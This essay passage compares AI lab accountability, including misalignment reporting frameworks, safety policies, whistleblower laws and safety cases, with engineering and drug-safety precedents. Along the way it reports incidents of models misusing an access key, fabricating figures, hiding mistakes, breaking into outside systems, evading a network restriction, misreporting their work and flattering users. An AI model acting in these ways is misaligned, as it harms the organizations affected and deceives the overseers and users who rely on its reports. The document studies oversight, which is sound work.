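The six reports of 16 September came with new rules, set out in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that any employee may flag a case in which a model's behavior was inconsistent with its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Safety and alignment staff then decide whether to publish it. They aim to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those that affect other organizations, have no fixed timetable, though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

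According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI reported six incidents, at least two of which it had found on 25 May, 114 days earlier. In one, a model used an access key without permission and then made up figures when it couldn't find the ones it wanted. In another, which OpenAI found in July, models hid their mistakes from the user during training.

But the deadlines apply where outsiders have the least at stake. The Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), and it seems the Medicare breach would have too. OpenAI has a decent reason to delay telling the public, because announcing a weakness before its owner has repaired it helps other intruders. That reason doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner, for whom a fixed deadline, like the ten days that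 American pilots have, would make much more sense.

The labs may also be admitting the errors that are easiest to admit. When a report describes what a model did, readers naturally blame the model. The published reports contain much less about the decisions people made, such as running the June test without the full safeguards and connecting the model to the internet.

### Flattery and a faulty curve

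Labs and the groups that test their models also make errors in training and measurement, which usually put nobody's computers at risk.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company said that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behavior felt slightly off before the release. OpenAI had released the update anyway because tests with users looked good, a decision it now called "the wrong call".

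OpenAI's admission was unusually specific, but it came after users had been complaining for days. The testers had much the same problem as Boisjoly. They had an impression, while the people who favored release had measurements, and the release went ahead. OpenAI did not name the testers, and we don't know how hard they pushed.

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, corrected a mistake in its estimates of time horizons, its best-known measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In March, METR (2026) explained that it had made a mistake with regularization, a statistical technique that keeps such a curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it cut the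 time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

METR's figures appear in many arguments about how fast AI is improving, and the mistake corrected in March had made recent progress look faster than it was. According to a METR note (2026), one of the original study's main authors had already complained in January that people overstated the precision of the figures, and had pointed out that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work by itself. Those were limitations of the method, not errors, so the March correction is the better example of a disclosed error. In a progress report, METR (2026) lists the correction among its publications, next to its research.

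METR also disclosed its own error to the people who relied on the numbers. This was much easier than what LeMessurier did, because nobody was in danger and a lawsuit was unlikely. Researchers expect to publish corrections, and a measuring organization that never published any would be hard to trust.

### Errors without names

None of the lab employees named here has publicly disclosed a serious error of their own. If anyone else at a lab has, the case is not widely known. Kokotajlo, Adler, Turner and Coxon criticized the companies they had left. Hubinger described a problem that nobody has solved. Kwon apologized for OpenAI, but there is no sign that the June test or the late email was his own mistake.

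This standard may be too strict, because LeMessurier had not done the faulty bolt calculations either, and he reported them as his firm's mistake. By that measure, his nearest counterparts are the members of OpenAI's security team who wrote to Services Australia. We don't know their names, who told them to write, or whether any of them wanted to write sooner.

Such acts could easily be happening without the public knowing. An engineer who finds a bug in her own training code can tell her team, fix it before the model's release and have no reason to mention it again. Many people work on each model, so it may be hard to establish who made a mistake. Staff also sign confidentiality agreements and often hold valuable shares in the company. OpenAI's framework covers the behavior of models, so an employee's mistake would become public through it only if it led a model to do something strange.

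The lack of names is not necessarily a bad sign. NASA removes them from pilots' reports too, and a lab that published the names of staff who had made mistakes would probably hear about fewer mistakes. But without names, an outsider can't tell a lab where people admit mistakes from one where they keep quiet, since both would publish the same few reports about models.

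## Could an AI lab employee do what LeMessurier or Kelsey did?

An employee who found a dangerous flaw in an AI model, or thought a model was not ready, would need some of what LeMessurier and Kelsey had: the power to stop the model or someone with that power who will listen, a default rule and burden of proof in their favor, clear evidence, protection, and a remedy. Several of these changed at the frontier AI labs during 2026. Almost nobody seems to have compared AI researchers with LeMessurier or Kelsey in print, so these parallels are new and some may not hold.

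### Who can stop a model

A lab's safety framework is its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The labs wrote these rules themselves and can change them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's safety leaders, reviews the tests and safeguards for each major model and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last published in April 2025, the chief executive or a designee then decides. OpenAI says its leaders can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

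It is fair to say that Kelsey filibustered for more than fourteen months. Her nearest counterpart at OpenAI is the chair of the advisory group, who makes any final decisions the group needs. But OpenAI's leaders appoint the chair and members to one-year terms and can go ahead without them.

Only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI (2025) said in a progress report for the Paris AI summit that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns. But the committee requests reports from the company's leaders, so an employee whose warning stopped with them would be in much the same position as Boisjoly and McDonald, whose objections never reached Aldrich.

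Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The decision needs approval from both bodies only when it depends heavily on a marginal-risk argument, which holds that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

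The officer is closer to Kelsey's position than anybody at OpenAI, because approving these decisions is part of the job. But Anthropic does not explain what happens if the officer refuses to approve a decision that the chief executive supports, or who could replace the officer, and Kelsey's power had the same weakness.

Google's arrangements are harder to judge. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would release a model with certain critical capabilities only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had approved the safety argument for it. According to Google (2026), DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added a section on governance. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critic calls the section "thin" and objects that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability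 to outsiders.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which could handle complex tasks with less human help, in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done and tended to go beyond its task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on both points. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the earlier model in two safety evaluations, and that major developers have rarely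 shelved a model for safety reasons.

A lab can hold back a finished product, even just before its annual developer conference. That is good evidence about the company but weaker evidence about its employees, because the reports do not identify who made the decision. Under OpenAI's framework, it was Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he had designated. Jain may have recommended holding the product back, but we don't know whether any of the leaders wanted to release it. If none of them did, the case is more like Citicorp, where Reed and Wriston were willing to listen, than Kelsey's long dispute with Merrell.

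Commercial reasons also favored waiting. Customers have little use for an agent that misreports its own work, and OpenAI was apologizing to Australia that same day. Delaying a model that was dangerous because it worked so well would be a harder test.

GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, was closer to that. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's framework. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, which followed the rules because a Critical rating calls for more protection but does not forbid release.

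But in 2025 OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In mid-August it was still rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, its announcement about Astra still referred readers to the 2025 version. The rewrite may have been nearly finished, and the stronger safeguards may have been good, but the model seems to have reached that level before OpenAI updated the framework.

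### The pledge Anthropic gave up

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* on 24 February 2026, seven months before OpenAI shelved its model. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

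Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives a fuller reason, which is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

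Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument about their own models, it will wait until it can match them. It may pause at other times but has not promised to.

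The argument about competitors has some force. It didn't apply to thalidomide, because the law bound every drug company and nobody else could sell the drug while Kelsey waited. But the argument applies mainly to dangers that another lab would create anyway. Anthropic's misconfigured tests led its models to break into three organizations, and stopping those tests would have helped no matter what OpenAI was doing.

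Critics disagree about how much changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He still prefers an open change to a broken promise that nobody admits. Participants in a LessWrong forum discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, debate whether the original idea ever required a company to pause alone. One points to an earlier description in which a company would delay "if needed", and thinks it would be odd to read this as only if others delayed too.

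Either way, an employee who doubts a model's safeguards can no longer cite a rule requiring the company to show that they are adequate, as he could before February. He would now have to win an argument about risks, benefits and competitors with the two people who make the final decision, which Kelsey did not have to do.

### What happens if nobody objects

In 1960 a drug could go on sale because a reviewer missed a sixty-day deadline. The AI labs' rules for releasing models are better. At OpenAI, a model rated High, the level below Critical, must have sufficient safeguards before release. OpenAI also says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, that it has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold only because it could not rule this out. Kelsey took a similar approach to drugs.

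Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. But the model that got into the Australian Medicare portal was an experimental one that OpenAI never meant to release.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training runs in August until they met stricter requirements. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said people would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes to get there," according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing involved, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 20 September a model in training got around a network restriction and reached the internet, and OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most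 capable models for 11 days.

ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), reports that OpenAI has also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. ITHome does not report who may give the order, which matters to an employee at least as much as the speed.

OpenAI went further on 28 September, the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Ideally, these would be safety cases, organized arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls them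 an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can soon make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because each new level of capability brings surprises.

If labs had to write safety cases, they would bear the burden of proof, as the drug manufacturer did in Kelsey's case. An employee who doubted that a training run was safe could ask for the safety case and list its gaps, without having to prove that the run was dangerous. Google has required safety cases for some releases since 2025, and later that year it extended the requirement to large internal uses of its most capable models, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

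The value of a safety case depends on who reads it, though. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had missed the key dangers, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe. Merrell's application was also a kind of safety case, and it failed because three people who did not work for Merrell read it. AI labs would mostly be reading their own safety cases.

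### An FDA for AI

The obvious way to get an independent reader is to require government approval before release. In May 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus asked a US Senate committee for a safety review like the FDA's before companies released AI systems widely. At the same hearing Altman proposed a new agency to license the most powerful models. *Safe before sale*, published later that year by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, made a detailed case for learning from the FDA. Anthropic has endorsed part of the idea, writing in its April 2026 policy that third parties should probably decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Neither California nor the European Union requires labs to get models approved before release.

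Daniel Carpenter, whose history of the FDA gives the agency much of the credit for Kelsey's decision, examined the proposal with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They are cautious about it. A drug is a fixed substance, but developers keep altering AI models and building other things on top of them, so it is hard to say exactly what the product is. Regulators would also face harms that nobody knows how to estimate, dangers that can spread beyond a product's users, and responsibility divided among many companies. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that regulators first need to experiment and improve their tests, which may make some of these difficulties manageable.

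Requiring approval also does harm when it delays a useful product. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. How much patients lost is disputed, but the harm from such delays rarely makes the newspapers, and the same would be true if a regulator delayed a useful AI model.

Requiring approval before sale would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was only testing the model. Merrell also gave away its pills as part of testing. The 1963 regulations are therefore the closer precedent, because they applied before a company gave a drug to anyone. An equivalent for AI would begin with large training runs and tests. It would also avoid some of the difficulty of defining the product, since a training run is easier to identify than everything a company later builds from it.

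### Whom to tell, and with what protection

An employee who can't stop a model may still be able to report it. Two laws and a bill in Congress would protect people who do, but they cover different people and different kinds of reports.

| | Who has protection | What they can report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose work is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Contractors, most other staff, and smaller dangers |
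| EU whistleblower directive, which has applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Dangers that break no rule |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Everyone, until Congress passes it |

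SB 53 protects employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company who can investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who knew about the Medicare breach in August and wanted OpenAI to tell Australia sooner would probably not have qualified. He might have had some protection under California's general whistleblower law, but only if he reasonably believed the company was breaking the law.

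The EU's directive covers more people, and the European Commission's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. A whistleblower can normally go to the press only in an emergency or after reporting to the authorities without result. It is unclear how much the directive would help a researcher in San Francisco dismissed by an American company.

The American bill comes closest to the situation of Boisjoly or the BART engineers, because it covers a danger that the company failed to deal with, even if no law forbade it. It has sponsors from both parties, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

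The labs also have internal policies for raising safety concerns. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The company promises to protect them from retaliation, to give the board quarterly updates, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. This covers much of what Kokotajlo and his co-signers asked for in 2024, but not a route to regulators. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of its framework and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's advice.

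These channels are for reporting breaches of the company's own policy, so their value depends on how much the policy forbids. When Anthropic replaced a firm rule with a judgment about risks and benefits, it also reduced what an employee could report as a breach. SB 53 lessens this problem by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under that law. But Anthropic and OpenAI both meet the legal requirements in documents separate from their better-known policies, so an employee would have to know which document contains which promise.

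Outside reviewers might help too. Anthropic commits to an external review of a risk report when the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits something important. The Trust can also ask for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see nearly everything and may publish criticism, including of Anthropic's conduct, but they have no veto, and their comments may arrive after the board has seen the report. OpenAI says only that it may consult outside experts.

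Robertson had no veto at Citicorp either. He was useful because the insurers' lawyers trusted him to judge what LeMessurier told them. An outside reviewer could do the same for a board that can't tell whether a worried researcher is right, but only if the reviewer heard from the researcher as well as from the people who wrote the report.

Licensed engineers can also point to their license when they resist pressure. The law requires their signature on some work, and they can answer that they would lose their license if they signed. AI researchers and software engineers rarely have a license, so they can rarely make this argument. American states began offering a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, members must report risks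 and may have to blow the whistle, but nobody needs to belong to the society to work at a lab. The difference should not be overstated, since most American engineers who work for manufacturers don't need a license either, and *Challenger* flew even though Boisjoly and McDonald knew their duty.

### The number and the repair

LeMessurier brought the bank an estimate of the risk and a way to repair the building. Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Spread evenly, that is a little over 1% a year, compared with about 6% a year for LeMessurier's building. The AI estimate is lower but concerns everyone alive, so its size doesn't explain why it has moved people less.

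Hubinger's figure is much harder to check than LeMessurier's claim, because it is a considered opinion about a kind of system that does not exist yet. Robertson could look at the loads, the bolts and the wind data, and tell the lawyers whether LeMessurier's concerns were sound. Other informed people give much lower numbers than Hubinger, and he has no calculation that they are overlooking. There is also no agreed remedy comparable to LeMessurier's welding plan, and proposals range from better monitoring to stopping development altogether.

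Evidence about a particular model can be easier to check and act on. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own actions in tests that other people at OpenAI could repeat, and the remedy was to keep selling the company's existing model, much as American patients kept taking their existing sleeping pills while Kelsey withheld approval of thalidomide. A lab can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers within days, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o. LeMessurier had no such option. A lab also lacks it once it has published a model for others to download, because it can't recall the copies.

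### How far the examples carry over

The best argument that an AI lab employee could do what LeMessurier or Kelsey did starts with the burden of proof, which in Kelsey's case fell on the drug company. OpenAI now argues in print that developers should bear that burden during training, and cites industries that already use safety cases. In 2026 it also paused work until the work met a standard, and it dropped a planned release. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slower pace, so a worried employee may find people in authority who will listen, which Thiokol's engineers did not. On this view, the labs mainly lack an independent reviewer, and governments have created such reviewers before.

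The Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt makes much of the opposing case in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), though he was writing about AI ethics in general. He argues that AI development lacks four things that make medical ethics work: common aims and a duty to the patient, a professional history with settled norms, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Anthropic's argument about competitors is that even a company that wants to wait may achieve little by waiting alone. The final decision at every lab also normally belongs to someone whose company gains from going ahead. Kelsey could hold out because her employer, the FDA, did not sell the drug she was reviewing.

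Mittelstadt's list weakens the comparison with LeMessurier less than the comparison with Kelsey. Many errors in a lab are limited in scope and have a known fix, such as a test environment connected to the internet by mistake, a safety evaluation that scored answers wrongly, or a weakness that a model has found in someone else's system. An employee who discovers one can describe it, show it to a colleague and propose a fix the same day. He needs a manager who will not punish him and a company that will tell the people affected, but he does not need a license or a veto. The security team that wrote to Services Australia did describe the problem, but a month late.

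Kelsey's example suits the people who review models, but it should worry them because, under the current frameworks, they can hold out only as long as their leaders let them. The GPT-6.1 Astra case did not show what happens when leaders disagree with reviewers. Neither Kelsey's example nor LeMessurier's offers much to someone like Coxon, who objected to the whole race, because no reviewer or executive at Anthropic could have granted what he wanted.
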